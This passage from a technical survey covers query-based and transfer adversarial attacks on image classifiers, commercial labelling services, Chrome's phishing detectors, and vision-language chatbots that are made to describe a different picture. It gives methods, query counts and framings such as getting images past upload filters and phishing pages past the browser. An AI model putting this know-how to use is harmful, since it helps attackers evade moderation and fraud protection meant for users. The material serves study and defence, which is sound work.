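| (0.28, −0.96) | refused | (−0.28, 0.96) |
| (−0.96, −0.28) | refused | (0.96, 0.28) |

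The average of the last column, (0.22, 0.66), is the attacker's estimate of the direction that leads most directly out of the refused region. The true direction is (3, 4), so the estimate leans about 18 degrees too far towards b, but it is still useful. The attacker moves 0.5 in the estimated direction to (0.858, 0.674), and one query confirms that this point is allowed. A second binary search, from there back towards the original, ends at (0.455, 0.384).

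This image is 0.314 away from the original, down from 0.5, and no allowed image is closer than 0.30. The round took about 21 queries, none of which returned a score.

This is one round of HopSkipJump, the attack that Chen and colleagues introduced. Its estimate of the gradient direction at a boundary point x is

ĝ = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δuᵢ)·uᵢ,

where the uᵢ are B random directions of length 1 and δ is a small step. It closely resembles the NES estimate, with +1 or −1 in place of the score. It works only near the boundary, because anywhere else all the answers are the same. A binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so one answer is usually somewhat more common than the other. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average answer from each φ before multiplying, which makes the estimate less noisy.

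The length of the first step in each round is the current distance to the original divided by the square root of the round number, and the attacker halves the step until the label is wrong. Chen and colleagues proved that if the boundary is smooth and the gradient is known exactly, a version of this procedure with suitable step sizes converges to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. If the boundary is straight, that is the boundary point nearest the original. A curved boundary can have several such points, and the attack may settle on one much further from the original than the nearest.

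The two-dimensional example overstates how accurate the estimate is. With 150,528 dimensions and 100 random directions, the number HopSkipJump uses in its first round, the estimate has a cosine of only about 0.02 with the true gradient, compared with 0.95 in the example. Like NES, the attack works by making many small gains in a row. The published steps of both attacks are too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record.

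### From Boundary Attack to RayS

The earliest of these methods, Boundary Attack (2017), uses only one-query tests. It starts with an image just across the boundary, proposes a small random move that would bring it closer to the original, and keeps the move if the label is still wrong. It also queries points around the current image to decide how large the moves should be. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the original version took more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Chen and colleagues attribute part of this to the attack discarding rejected moves, even though each one contains information about where the boundary lies.

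OPT (2018) recovers something like a score. For every direction θ there is a distance g(θ) at which the label changes, and this distance is an ordinary number that usually changes a little when the direction does. The attacker can therefore estimate a gradient after all. OPT measures the distance along n slightly altered directions θ + rᵢ and computes

update = (1/n) · Σ [g(θ) − g(θ + rᵢ)]·rᵢ,

so that each alteration counts in proportion to how much it shortens the distance. OPT then doubles the size of the update for as long as the distance keeps falling. Every value of g requires a binary search, and in Debenedetti and colleagues' tests these searches used 98 per cent of all queries.

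Sign-OPT (2019) uses the same plan but replaces each measured difference with its sign, which takes a single query. HopSkipJump is almost the same, but it adds its random directions to the current boundary point instead of to the search direction.

Keeping only the sign of each difference, and not its size, loses little accuracy. For a straight boundary in many dimensions, the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 2/π, or 64 per cent, of what full measurements along the same directions would give. A full measurement takes about ten queries, while a sign takes one. With 1,000 queries, OPT can measure 100 directions and reach a cosine of about 0.026, while a sign-based attack can test 1,000 directions and reach about 0.065.

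The same arithmetic suggests that hiding scores protects a model less than the 2018 experiment would indicate. NES uses two queries for each direction, so in this ideal case a label at the boundary contributes slightly more to the estimate per query than a score does in NES. The label-only attacker needs additional queries, mainly for the binary searches that get back to the boundary after every step. But these add little compared with the 54-fold increase in the 2018 experiment, so much of that increase must have come from the method and not from the missing score.

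RayS (2020) searches for an attack direction without estimating gradients. It is designed for limits on the largest change to any pixel value, so it considers only directions made of +1s and −1s, which push every value up or down by the same amount, as in the linear example. It flips all the signs in one rectangular region of the image, uses one query to test whether the boundary is now nearer, and measures the new distance only if it is. Flipping whole regions makes sense for the same reason that Square Attack changes whole patches.

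### How far the query counts fell

Debenedetti and colleagues ran untargeted versions of all five attacks on a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier, using 500 images. The table gives the number of queries each attack needed to reduce the median distance to a fixed value.

| Attack | Required median distance | Total queries (median) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | Euclidean distance of 10 | 9,731 |
| Boundary Attack | Euclidean distance of 10 | 4,555 |
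| Sign-OPT | Euclidean distance of 10 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | Euclidean distance of 10 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump | largest change of 8/255 | 3,591 |
| RayS | largest change of 8/255 | 328 |

Going from measured distances to signs cut the count from 9,731 to 2,873, and HopSkipJump cut it further to 1,752. (In every case at least half the queries came back with the label that the attacker was trying to escape, which on a moderated site would mean a refused upload.)

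The RayS figure isn't directly comparable with those based on Euclidean distance, because it limits the largest change to any pixel value. An image that RayS has changed by the full 8/255 in every pixel value is at a Euclidean distance of about 12 from the original, so it would fail the Euclidean test. When both attacks are judged by the largest change to any pixel value, RayS needs about an eleventh as many queries as HopSkipJump. The table doesn't show that RayS gets stuck before it reaches very small distances, because it keeps only changes that help immediately. Given enough queries, HopSkipJump overtakes it. This would rarely matter to someone trying to get a picture past a filter, since changes of the size that RayS finds are usually small enough.

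The ranking of the older attacks depends on the number of queries. In Chen and colleagues' tests on 100 ImageNet images, OPT was ahead of Boundary Attack after 5,000 queries, with a median Euclidean distance of 13.9 against 32.0, but behind after 20,000, with 5.3 against 2.7. Their HopSkipJump got below a distance of 10 with 1,000 queries, not 1,752. Settings, starting images and stopping points all affect these counts, so a twofold difference between papers means little, but the improvement since 2017 is much larger than that.

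### Targeted and untargeted counts don't mix

It is tempting to put the 2.7 million queries of 2018 next to the 328 of RayS and conclude that label-only attacks have become 8,000 times cheaper. But the first figure is for targeted attacks and the second for untargeted ones. Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump both ways on the same ResNet-50 network, with these median Euclidean distances:

| Queries | Untargeted | Targeted |
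|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.75 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 2.30 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 0.84 | 10.95 |

A targeted attack needed 20,000 queries to get roughly as close to the original image as an untargeted attack got with 1,000. The target label's region may lie far beyond the nearest decision boundary. Chen and colleagues add that their targeted attack starts from an arbitrary image of the target class, and a bad starting image can leave it stuck far from the original.

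Their targeted results under the other distance measure allow a rough comparison with 2018. After 20,000 queries, the median of the largest pixel change was 0.091. This is nearly twice the 0.05 that Ilyas and colleagues allowed, but the attack used less than 1 per cent as many queries. The networks and images were different, so the comparison supports only the general conclusion that targeted label-only attacks also need far fewer queries than they did in 2018.

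The untargeted figures are the relevant ones for an upload filter with two outcomes, but those from ImageNet may understate how hard the attack is. ImageNet's labels include more than a hundred dog breeds, so an untargeted attack on a photograph of a terrier succeeds if the network labels it as a different breed of terrier. To get the same photograph past a filter that forbids all dogs, an attacker would have to make the filter classify it as something other than a dog.

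### Four commercial labelling services

In January 2026 a research team published a label-only attack called DPAttack and tested it on commercial services and research networks. Like RayS, it searches over directions made of +1s and −1s, but it starts with a much better guess, which it makes without any queries. It divides the original picture into small blocks and measures how strongly fine and coarse patterns vary from block to block. It then generates noise with the same mix of patterns and keeps only the signs. On ResNet-50, the median distance to the boundary along this first direction, measured as the largest pixel change, was 0.069, compared with 0.533 along RayS's starting direction. The attack then flips signs in groups that follow the patches already present in the noise.

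With ε = 0.05, DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 55 per cent of 200 images within 50 queries, 92 per cent within 500 and all of them within 3,000. At the 3,000-query limit, it used an average of 180 queries. Square Attack, which uses the network's scores, needed an average of 74 on the same kind of network with the same bound. The two tests used different images and query limits, but if the figures are roughly comparable, an untargeted attacker now needs two or three times as many queries when the scores are hidden.

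The team's comparisons with older attacks are less convincing. In its tests, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21 per cent of the ResNet-50 images within 5,000 queries. Chen and colleagues had reported a median change of 0.017 after the same number of queries, which would put well over half of their images inside the same bound. The team had retuned HopSkipJump for very small query budgets, which may have made it perform much worse with larger ones.

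For the commercial test, the team sent randomly chosen ImageNet photographs to the image-labelling services of Imagga, Google Cloud Vision, Tencent and Baidu. The team usually tested 200 images, but the success rates here are all whole percentages, which would also fit a sample of 100. The attacks were untargeted. The table shows the success rate, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets, for the version of DPAttack that adapts its block size to the target. ADBA, from 2025, was the strongest competing attack in the team's other tests.

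| Service | ADBA, ε = 0.05 | DPAttack, ε = 0.05 | DPAttack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% (105) | 100% (20) | 100% (16) |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% (28) | 100% (19) | 100% (16) |
| Tencent | 33% (26) | 75% (20) | 97% (16) |
| Baidu | 65% (26) | 90% (20) | 99% (16) |

This is much better evidence than LabSix's single pair of pictures because it covers many images and four companies, includes query counts, and the altered pictures had to still work after whatever processing each service applied. Keeping the scores and the model secret didn't protect the top label.

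A wrong top label may be of little use to an attacker, because a general labeller chooses from thousands of overlapping terms. Google's service, for example, gave the LabSix picture both "dog" and "dog like mammal". If a test counts every change of the top label as a success, it would count a swap between those two, or a change from "skiing" to "snow" on a photograph of skiers. Something like this seems to have happened with DPAttack. The same version that fooled Google's service every time, with an average of 19 queries, succeeded only 55 per cent of the time on ResNet-50 within 50 queries. It is more likely that the top label on Google's service was easier to change than that a large commercial system was so much more fragile than a standard research network.

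The low query counts support the same conclusion. Twenty answers are too few to learn much about a boundary in 150,000 dimensions, so the initial noise, which the attacker can generate without contacting the service, must account for most of the attack's success. A useful baseline would be how often random speckle of the same strength changes the top label.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested something closer to an upload filter, a commercial detector that rates pictures from 1 to 5 for sexual content. They counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a refusal and gave RayS only that decision. To avoid collecting pornography, they used 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had confidently marked as unsafe. RayS needed 225 queries to bring the median change down to 32/255, or about 0.125. That is two and a half times the smaller bound in the DPAttack test and four times the change RayS reached on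 ResNet-50 with 328 queries. The researchers suspect that rounding pixel values to 8 bits was the main obstacle. The changes were visible, but viewers could still tell what the pictures showed, so the pictures would still serve someone trying to publish them.

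## Attacks prepared on a substitute model

An attacker can also prepare an adversarial image on their own surrogate model and send the target only the finished image. With white-box access to the surrogate, they can take hundreds of gradient steps without querying the service. Whether the service returns scores, labels or nothing then matters much less, but the attack depends on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another.

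The attacker can query the target and train a surrogate to imitate it, or avoid those queries by downloading a public model built for a similar task.

### Training an imitation of the target

Papernot and colleagues trained surrogates using only the labels that the target returned. Their main targets recognised handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. The attack had five steps:

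1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit, and get a label for each from the target.

2. Choose a network architecture suited to images and train a surrogate on the labelled collection.

3. Make a new image from each existing one, x + λ·sign(∇F(x)), where F is the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave x, and λ is a small step such as 0.1. This doubles the collection.

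4. Get labels for the new images from the target, retrain the surrogate, and repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.

5. Make adversarial examples with the surrogate's gradient and send them to the target.

The third step keeps the number of queries manageable by placing new images where the surrogate's output changes quickly, because the target's labels there do the most to correct the surrogate's decision boundaries. When the researchers used random noise to pick the images instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

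The researchers first attacked a network that MetaMind, a company offering automated training, had built from digit images they uploaded. They knew nothing about the network's architecture. It classified 94.97 per cent of digits correctly. A substitute that started from 150 standard test images classified 81.2 per cent correctly, and one that started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad classified 67 per cent correctly. Yet the target misread 84.24 per cent of the adversarial examples made on the better substitute and 78.72 per cent of those made on the worse one. A substitute can therefore be useful to an attacker even if it classifies poorly, as long as its decision boundaries are roughly where the target's are.

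800 queries were enough to build a simple linear substitute for a model trained on the same digits by Amazon's or Google's service. The Amazon model misclassified 96.19 per cent of 10,000 images altered using the substitute, and the Google model 88.94 per cent. An attacker can reuse a substitute for any number of images, whereas the attacks in the previous two sections have to start again with each one.

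These were easy targets, though. The perturbation bound was 0.3, six times the usual limit in the ImageNet experiments, but a black-and-white digit is still readable after a change that large. The images had only 784 pixel values and ten labels, and the researchers' results indicate that larger inputs and more complex models require more queries. All the targets were models that the services had custom-trained, not their commercial image labellers.

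Surrogates also get around defences that only hide the target's gradient, because the attacker never uses that gradient. Defences that move the target's decision boundaries work better. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples with a bound of 0.3. Only 1.31 per cent of surrogate-made examples with the same bound then fooled it, but 10.3 per cent of those with a bound of 0.4 did.

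### Borrowing a public model

For photographs, an attacker can download a network trained on ImageNet instead of training one to imitate the target. If the operator built its classifier by fine-tuning a public model, the attacker may have a model closely related to the target. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses the term "one-shot" for the strictest version of the attack, in which the attacker gets no feedback from the target and can't adjust the picture.

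In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested whether adversarial examples made on one network also fool another, using five public ImageNet networks and 100 photographs. Untargeted examples fooled a second network between 61 and 95 per cent of the time, but at most 4 per cent of targeted examples received the attacker's chosen label from a second network.

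### Why examples transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues extended their linear argument to explain transfer. They argued that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one model's weights also changes the other's score. Papernot and colleagues found some support for this on images of digits. The signs of the surrogate's and the target's gradients agreed far more often than expected by chance, mostly in the middle of the image, where the digit is. Surrogates whose examples transferred less well also agreed with the target on fewer pixels.

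On ImageNet, however, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 would look close to zero but be nearly 20 times what chance produces. In the linear example, a perturbation with that cosine would move the score about 20 times as far as random speckle. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (Juuti, Atli and Asokan, 2019) cites a later finding that the cosine between two models' gradients reliably predicts transfer.

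Liu and colleagues proposed that different networks' decision boundaries align even where their gradients don't. They altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, one network's gradient and a random direction. The region in which the fish was still recognised had nearly the same outline for all five networks, and it was narrower along the gradient. Aligned boundaries would explain untargeted transfer well, but the plots cover only one photograph.

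Transfer between two models also works better in one direction than the other, which it should not if their boundaries simply coincided. In the same experiments, examples made on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89 per cent of the time, while examples made on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 only 61 per cent. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, review this objection and answer that only the individual example matters, and that it transfers if the target has a boundary between the original picture and the altered one. This is true by definition, but it doesn't explain why two models' boundaries so often fall in similar places.

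A surrogate's architecture seems to matter at least as much as its training data in determining whether attacks transfer to the target. Training data largely determines where the boundaries go, but the surrogate trained on trackpad drawings did nearly as well as the one trained on standard digits, though both learned from the target's labels. When Juuti and colleagues attacked VGG16, adding the closely related VGG11 to their surrogates raised the success rate from 54 to 85 per cent, even though all the networks involved had been trained on ImageNet.

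Another explanation is that networks trained on photographs rely on the same features, so a perturbation that imitates those features fools many of them. The evidence for this is indirect. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that perturbations that failed to transfer looked like uniform noise, while successful ones contained recognisable details of the target picture. Shared features would also produce partly aligned boundaries and slightly aligned gradients, so these explanations are compatible.

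Targeted attacks transfer less well because the altered image must fall in the chosen label's region in both networks, not just outside the correct label's region. Liu and colleagues found that the networks' labels differed more at points farther from the photograph, and that no network assigned more than 21 of its 1,000 labels in the plane they examined. The chosen label's region may therefore be elsewhere in the second network, or much smaller.

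### Attacking several surrogates at once

A picture that fools several different networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for an altered image x′ that minimises

−log(α₁J₁(x′) + … + αₖJₖ(x′)) + λ·d(x, x′).

Jᵢ(x′) is the probability that surrogate i assigns to the target label, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and d measures the distance from the original image x. The first term falls as the average probability of the target label rises, and the second penalises visible changes. In the experiments, all surrogates had equal weight and λ was zero, so only the step size and the limit of 100 steps kept the image close to the original.

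When four networks served as surrogates and the fifth as the target, the target assigned the attacker's chosen label to between 11 and 46 per cent of targeted examples. With a single surrogate, the figure was at most 4 per cent. The changes to the images averaged about 30 of the 255 brightness steps, more than twice the maximum that a bound of 0.05 allows.

The researchers then sent the pictures to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and list of labels they didn't know. Clarifai gave labels close to the target to 18 of the 100 targeted examples made on four surrogates, and to 2 of the 100 made on VGG-16 alone. Since Clarifai used different labels from ImageNet, the researchers had to judge closeness themselves. For example, Clarifai gave a photograph of a dog sled with the target "rosehip" the labels "cherry", "branch" and "fruit".

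ResNet-152, the network left out of the surrogates, had assigned the exact target label to 38 per cent of the same 100 pictures. The success rate on the commercial service was less than half of that, even with a looser definition of success. Avoiding the correct answer was much easier, with 76 per cent of the pictures receiving labels unrelated to the original photograph.

### Starting with surrogates and finishing with queries

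An attacker who can send the target a few queries can adjust the picture along the way instead of relying on one finished version. Juuti and colleagues combined surrogates with the partial-information attack, for a target that returns only its top label and that label's score. As in the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, the picture starts as a dog and gradually turns into the skiers. But each step's direction comes from the gradients of about ten public networks instead of from 50 or 100 queries.

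The attack also sends nothing to the target until the picture is within the final allowed distance of the skiers picture, and then it tests one candidate after another. If several fail in a row, the attack returns to the last picture that the target labelled "dog" with a score of at least 20 per cent. One variant randomly selects different surrogates at each step, which makes the candidates more varied.

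Juuti and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs with a bound of 0.05. The table compares a single picture made on the surrogates, the variant with random selections, and the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues, with queries per success in brackets.

| Target | One picture, one query | Surrogates, up to 1,000 queries (median) | NES, up to 100,000 queries (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
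| Inception-v3 | 12% | 75% (14) | 88% (44,158) |
| VGG16 | 47% | 90% (13) | 94% (28,875) |
| ResNet-101 | 47% | 93% (12) | 89% (32,864) |
| ResNet-152 | 58% | 96% (11) | 91% (34,689) |

Setting 14 queries against 44,158 exaggerates the saving, because the first figure is a median and the second an average. A strategy that used only surrogates to make its candidates averaged between 28 and 107 queries, so the real saving was a factor of roughly 400 to 1,200. (The paper's introduction says that Ilyas and colleagues needed 350,000 queries in this setting. A later passage gives about 50,000, which agrees with the median they reported.)

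Of the four targets, Inception-v3 is the best guide to an attack on an unknown service, because the surrogates included close relatives of the other three but no Inception network, and because it enlarged each picture before classifying it. A single attempt against it worked only 12 per cent of the time, but a handful of yes-or-no tests raised the success rate considerably. The surrogates evidently showed a useful direction in which to change the picture much more often than they produced a working picture at the first attempt.

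The team also repeated the skier demonstration on Google Cloud Vision with a bound of 0.1, this time aiming for "Canidae", the dog family. This took about 500 queries on average, compared with 20,000 for the original attack, a figure the team estimated from the number of gradient steps. The service was also changing. In January 2019, about 400 queries were enough with half the bound, and by March the original LabSix picture no longer worked.

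Later hybrids need even fewer queries if the target returns scores. The method in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) uses these scores to adjust each surrogate's weight. With 20 surrogates, it searches over 20 weights instead of hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and its targeted attacks on research networks succeeded almost every time within 50 queries.

### One public surrogate against Baidu

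Much current research tries to improve transfer from a single surrogate, usually by looking for images that stay adversarial when their pixels change slightly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, 2025) tested such an attack on Baidu's image-recognition service, which distinguishes more than 100,000 categories. They made untargeted examples from 60 random photographs, using Inception-v3 as the only surrogate and a perturbation bound of about 0.063.

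The test counted an attack as successful under a weaker definition if Baidu's top label was wrong, and under a stricter one if the correct label was missing from the top five. The paper's attack beat its rivals by at least 5 per cent under both definitions, but 5 per cent of the 60 photographs is only three. The test confirms that a public network from 2015 can still help to fool a commercial service, but it is too small to rank the attacks.

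In their laboratory tests, the attack used the same single surrogate and succeeded 88 to 95 per cent of the time against other convolutional networks, the same type as Inception-v3. It succeeded 57 per cent of the time against ViT-B/16 and 59 per cent against PiT-S, both vision transformers. An attacker who doesn't know which type a service uses can't tell which of these rates to expect.

### Chatbots that describe the wrong picture

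Vision-language models, such as GPT-4o, take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Many contain an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. Public encoders such as CLIP can therefore serve as surrogates even if the attacker knows nothing about the rest of the model.

Li and colleagues start with two pictures, one to alter and one whose content the chatbot should report. At each of 300 steps, they cut a random piece out of each picture, enlarge both pieces to full size, and change the first picture so that three surrogate CLIP encoders give the two pieces more similar embeddings. They keep every pixel value within 16 of its original on a scale of 0 to 255. Random cropping was essential. When they compared whole pictures instead, the surrogates' embeddings became even more similar,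 but the attack transferred worst, which suggests that it had adapted too closely to the surrogates.

They reported success rates of 95 per cent on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 78 per cent on Gemini 2.0, 37 per cent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Preparing the pictures required no queries to these models. When the limit on changes to the pictures was cut to 4 brightness steps, success on GPT-4o fell to 26 per cent.

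In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked newer models using five surrogates and the same limit. Their attack matches both the overall embeddings and groups of small patches between the two pictures, and it varies brightness and colour balance during optimisation. The table compares its success rates with those of Li and colleagues' attack on the same 1,000 pairs of pictures.

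| Model | 2025 attack | 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 82.2% |

In August 2026 they added five newer models. The new attack succeeded on 56 to 61 per cent of pairs for the three GPT-5.6 models, 76 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 81 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude had been the hardest family to fool in 2025 but no longer was, so a model family's resistance to one attack is a poor guide to its resistance to another.

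All these rates depend heavily on the definition of success. The researchers had each chatbot describe the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues counted anything above 0.3 as a success, while Jia and colleagues required at least 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues' attack, in a separate test on GPT-4o, succeeded 22.4 per cent of the time at a threshold of 0.8 and 6.4 per cent at 0.9. At 0.9, the best attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded on 3.3 per cent of image pairs for GPT-5.2 and 12.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

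A threshold of 0.9 is probably too strict, since two honest descriptions of the same picture can score below it. But low thresholds accept very loose matches. Li and colleagues also gave each target picture several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 82 per cent of the pictures, but all of them for only 13 per cent.

This measure is the wrong one for an upload filter, because it records whether the target's content appears in the description, while someone hiding a weapon needs the weapon to disappear from it. A description that mentions both a cake and a gun could count as a success, yet the filter could still reject the image. Attacks could plausibly transfer to OpenAI's moderation model, which derives from GPT-4o, but these experiments asked chatbots to describe images, not to judge whether they were allowed.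 For assistants that click and buy on web pages, a changed description is also weaker evidence than a changed action, because the assistant may act on the page's text or ask its user first.

### Not knowing whether it will work

An attacker whose pictures succeed 80 per cent of the time still can't know whether a particular one will work. Katzir and Elovici argue that this makes transfer useless to anyone who can't risk a failure. Their example is a wanted person who has altered their appearance to get past an airport's face-recognition system and won't accept a 20 per cent chance of arrest.

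One experiment tested how well an attacker who knew almost everything about a target could predict whether an adversarial example would fool it. The experiment used one surrogate and 100 targets, all trained on the same digits with the same architecture and procedure, so that only the random starting weights differed. It generated 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images and measured the share of targets that each example fooled. That share varied little between examples made from the same image, with a standard deviation of 0.02, but much more across the whole collection, with a standard deviation of 0.18. An attacker could therefore train several models and test examples on them to estimate which images are likely to produce successful attacks. The attacker still wouldn't know whether a given example would fool a particular target.

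Their experiment probably understates how reliable transfer can be. They made the examples with a version of HopSkipJump, which stops right at the surrogate's decision boundary, so a small difference between the two models is enough to make the attack fail. Liu and colleagues found that examples with very small changes transferred poorly and that larger changes helped. An attacker who doesn't mind visible speckle can go well past the boundary, which makes transfer more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

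*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites Katzir and Elovici's result as a reason to test transfer in settings where failed attempts have serious consequences. Many uploaders are in a better position than the traveller at the airport. If a site refuses a picture and lets the user try another, the refusal gives the attacker feedback to continue with a hybrid attack. If the site gives no answer, the attacker may not find out that the picture failed until a reviewer removes it or closes the account.

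## Models that run in the visitor's browser

In the attacks described so far, the network ran on someone else's server. Some applications instead send the network to the user, so an attacker has the real model on their own machine and doesn't need a surrogate.

*TensorFlow.js* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google software library that runs networks inside web pages. A picture from the visitor's camera never has to leave the device, the answer comes without a round trip to a server, and the visitor installs nothing. The site also spends less on servers, because each visitor's machine does the computing. Browsers are fast enough if they use the graphics processor. On a 2014 laptop, a small image classifier called MobileNet took 49 milliseconds per picture with the graphics processor, compared with 3,426 in plain JavaScript.

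A developer usually trains the network with ordinary software and then converts it. The converter removes operations that only training needs, can store each weight in one byte instead of four, and packs the weights into 4-megabyte files, which browsers can easily cache. The web page loads these files from a web address, much as it loads pictures. TensorFlow Lite, a related format for phones and desktop programs, saves space in similar ways. None of this hides the network, because the device needs every weight and the order of the layers to compute the output, so the files have to contain them.

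How much access to the model helps an attacker depends on whom the model is supposed to stop. If a photo site ran its nudity filter only in the uploader's browser, the uploader could skip the check and send the file directly, without needing an adversarial example, so the site would have to repeat the check on its server. But when a browser warns its user about fraudulent websites, the attacker owns the website and can study their own copy of the browser, but can't change the visitor's copy. They need a page that the visitor's copy misjudges, and one such page can work on everybody who has the same model.

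### Chrome's older phishing classifier

A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or another company to collect passwords. Google's browser Chrome checks addresses against a list of known phishing pages, but a new page isn't on the list yet, so Chrome also runs a classifier on the pages that people visit. Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, examined the version in use at the time. It wasn't a deep network but a logistic regression, which is close to the linear example in the background section:

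L = w₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₂₁₃₀v₂₁₃₀, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Each v stands for a rule that combines up to four features of the page, such as a word in its text, part of its address or the presence of a form. If the score reached 0.5, Chrome requested a second check from Google's servers and blocked the page only if that check gave the same result.

Google publishes most of Chrome's code as an open-source browser, Chromium, which contained the same classifier. The weights were readable, but Google had hidden the feature names with a hash function, which scrambles text in a way that nobody can directly reverse. However, anyone can hash a guess and compare the results, and the number of common words and domain names is limited. The researchers identified 815 of the 1,009 features this way, which revealed 84.8 per cent of the rules completely and another 9.2 per cent in part.

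They then altered 100 real phishing pages, either by adding features with negative weights or by removing features with positive ones. All 100 evaded detection with either method. Adding six phrases to a page that imitated Chase Bank lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. This corresponds to a drop in L from about 6.6 to −1.0, or roughly 1.25 per phrase. Chrome didn't request a second check from Google's servers for pages scoring below 0.5, so the mistake went uncorrected.

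### The image classifier of 2023

Google later added checks of a page's appearance. According to the Chromium Blog's *Faster and more efficient phishing detection in M92* (2021), Chrome compared the colours of each page with those of known phishing sites, and a new version did this 50 times faster and used less battery. Speed matters because the check runs on people's own devices for the pages they open, and the need for speed limits how large a model Chrome can use.

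By 2023, Chrome also had a deep network to detect phishing pages. Miao, Feng and colleagues tested it and describe how it works in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023). Chrome takes a screenshot of the page, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it to 224 by 224, and passes it to a network with 55 hidden layers, stored in a 3.05-megabyte file. The network returns 19 scores, one for harmless pages and 18 for types of phishing, each with its own threshold. If any phishing score exceeds its threshold, Chrome treats the page as suspicious.

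Google doesn't explain the 18 types, and it hashed their labels. The researchers inferred from the outputs that the types probably stand for commonly imitated companies, such as Amazon and Netflix. An attacker can succeed without knowing what the types represent, by lowering the highest phishing score and raising the score for harmless pages.

The network was in TensorFlow Lite format, which supports running a network but not computing the gradients that most white-box attacks follow. Ordinary training software can calculate those gradients from the weights and layers, which the file contains. The researchers rebuilt the network in such software and made the copy imitate the original's rounding, because the compact format stores numbers as whole numbers from 0 to 255. On a test set of ten phishing pages and ten ordinary ones, the copy and the original both classified every page correctly.

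An attacker who couldn't rebuild the network could still have measured its gradient using finite differences. The enlarged screenshot contains no more information than the small one, which has 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 values, so two runs of the network for each value would take 13,824 runs. At 20 milliseconds per run, that is less than five minutes, and nobody else would see the queries. The attacker would need to make fairly large changes to each value, because the network rounds its scores to 256 levels.

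The researchers collected 135 real phishing pages that the image classifier detected. After they modified the pages, all 135 passed. Preparing a page took 10.7 minutes on average, on a laptop without using a graphics processor. Finding the changes to the small screenshot took only about a minute and a half. The rest of the time went into turning them into changes to the full-size page, a step needed because the screenshot is resized. Twenty of the pages also had to get past the older classifier, and adding harmless terms, another weakness known from 2016, still worked.

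The changes were hard to see. The researchers showed 23 computer science students original and modified pages for five seconds each and asked them to point out anything abnormal. The students correctly found a change in 34.0 per cent of the views of modified pages and reported one in 33.1 per cent of the views of originals. They may have done slightly better than these figures suggest, because an answer about a modified page counted only if it pointed to the right area.

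The result of 135 out of 135 applies only to the image classifier, not to Chrome's other protections. The researchers served the pages from their own computer to a Chromium build altered to check local pages, so Google's list of known addresses played no part. They also chose pages that the classifier had already caught. Many phishing pages don't need modification to avoid being blocked. For *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024) set up harmless imitations of phishing sites in April 2023, visited them with Chrome, and didn't report them to Google. Within a week, Google's list blocked 18 of 35 sites with an ordinary login form, but none of 35 comparable sites that didn't show a login form at first.

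### Two defences that were easy to add

Miao and colleagues tried to repair the classifier in two ways. After they retrained it on 50 of their modified pages, it detected all of the other 85. Separately, they blurred the screenshots with two standard noise filters before classification, which restored detection for 92 of the 135 pages, or 68 per cent.

The researchers tested neither defence against an attacker who knew about it. The retrained network would be downloaded to every user's computer like the old one, so an attacker could repeat the procedure on it. A filter is one more calculation before the first layer, and an attacker could include it in their copy of the network. The researchers accept that attackers could get around current defences, and recommend retraining the classifier regularly.

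They also didn't report how often the repaired classifiers flagged legitimate pages. The omission matters most for the retrained network, because a classifier that labeled every page as phishing would also have detected all 85.

### What Chrome has added since

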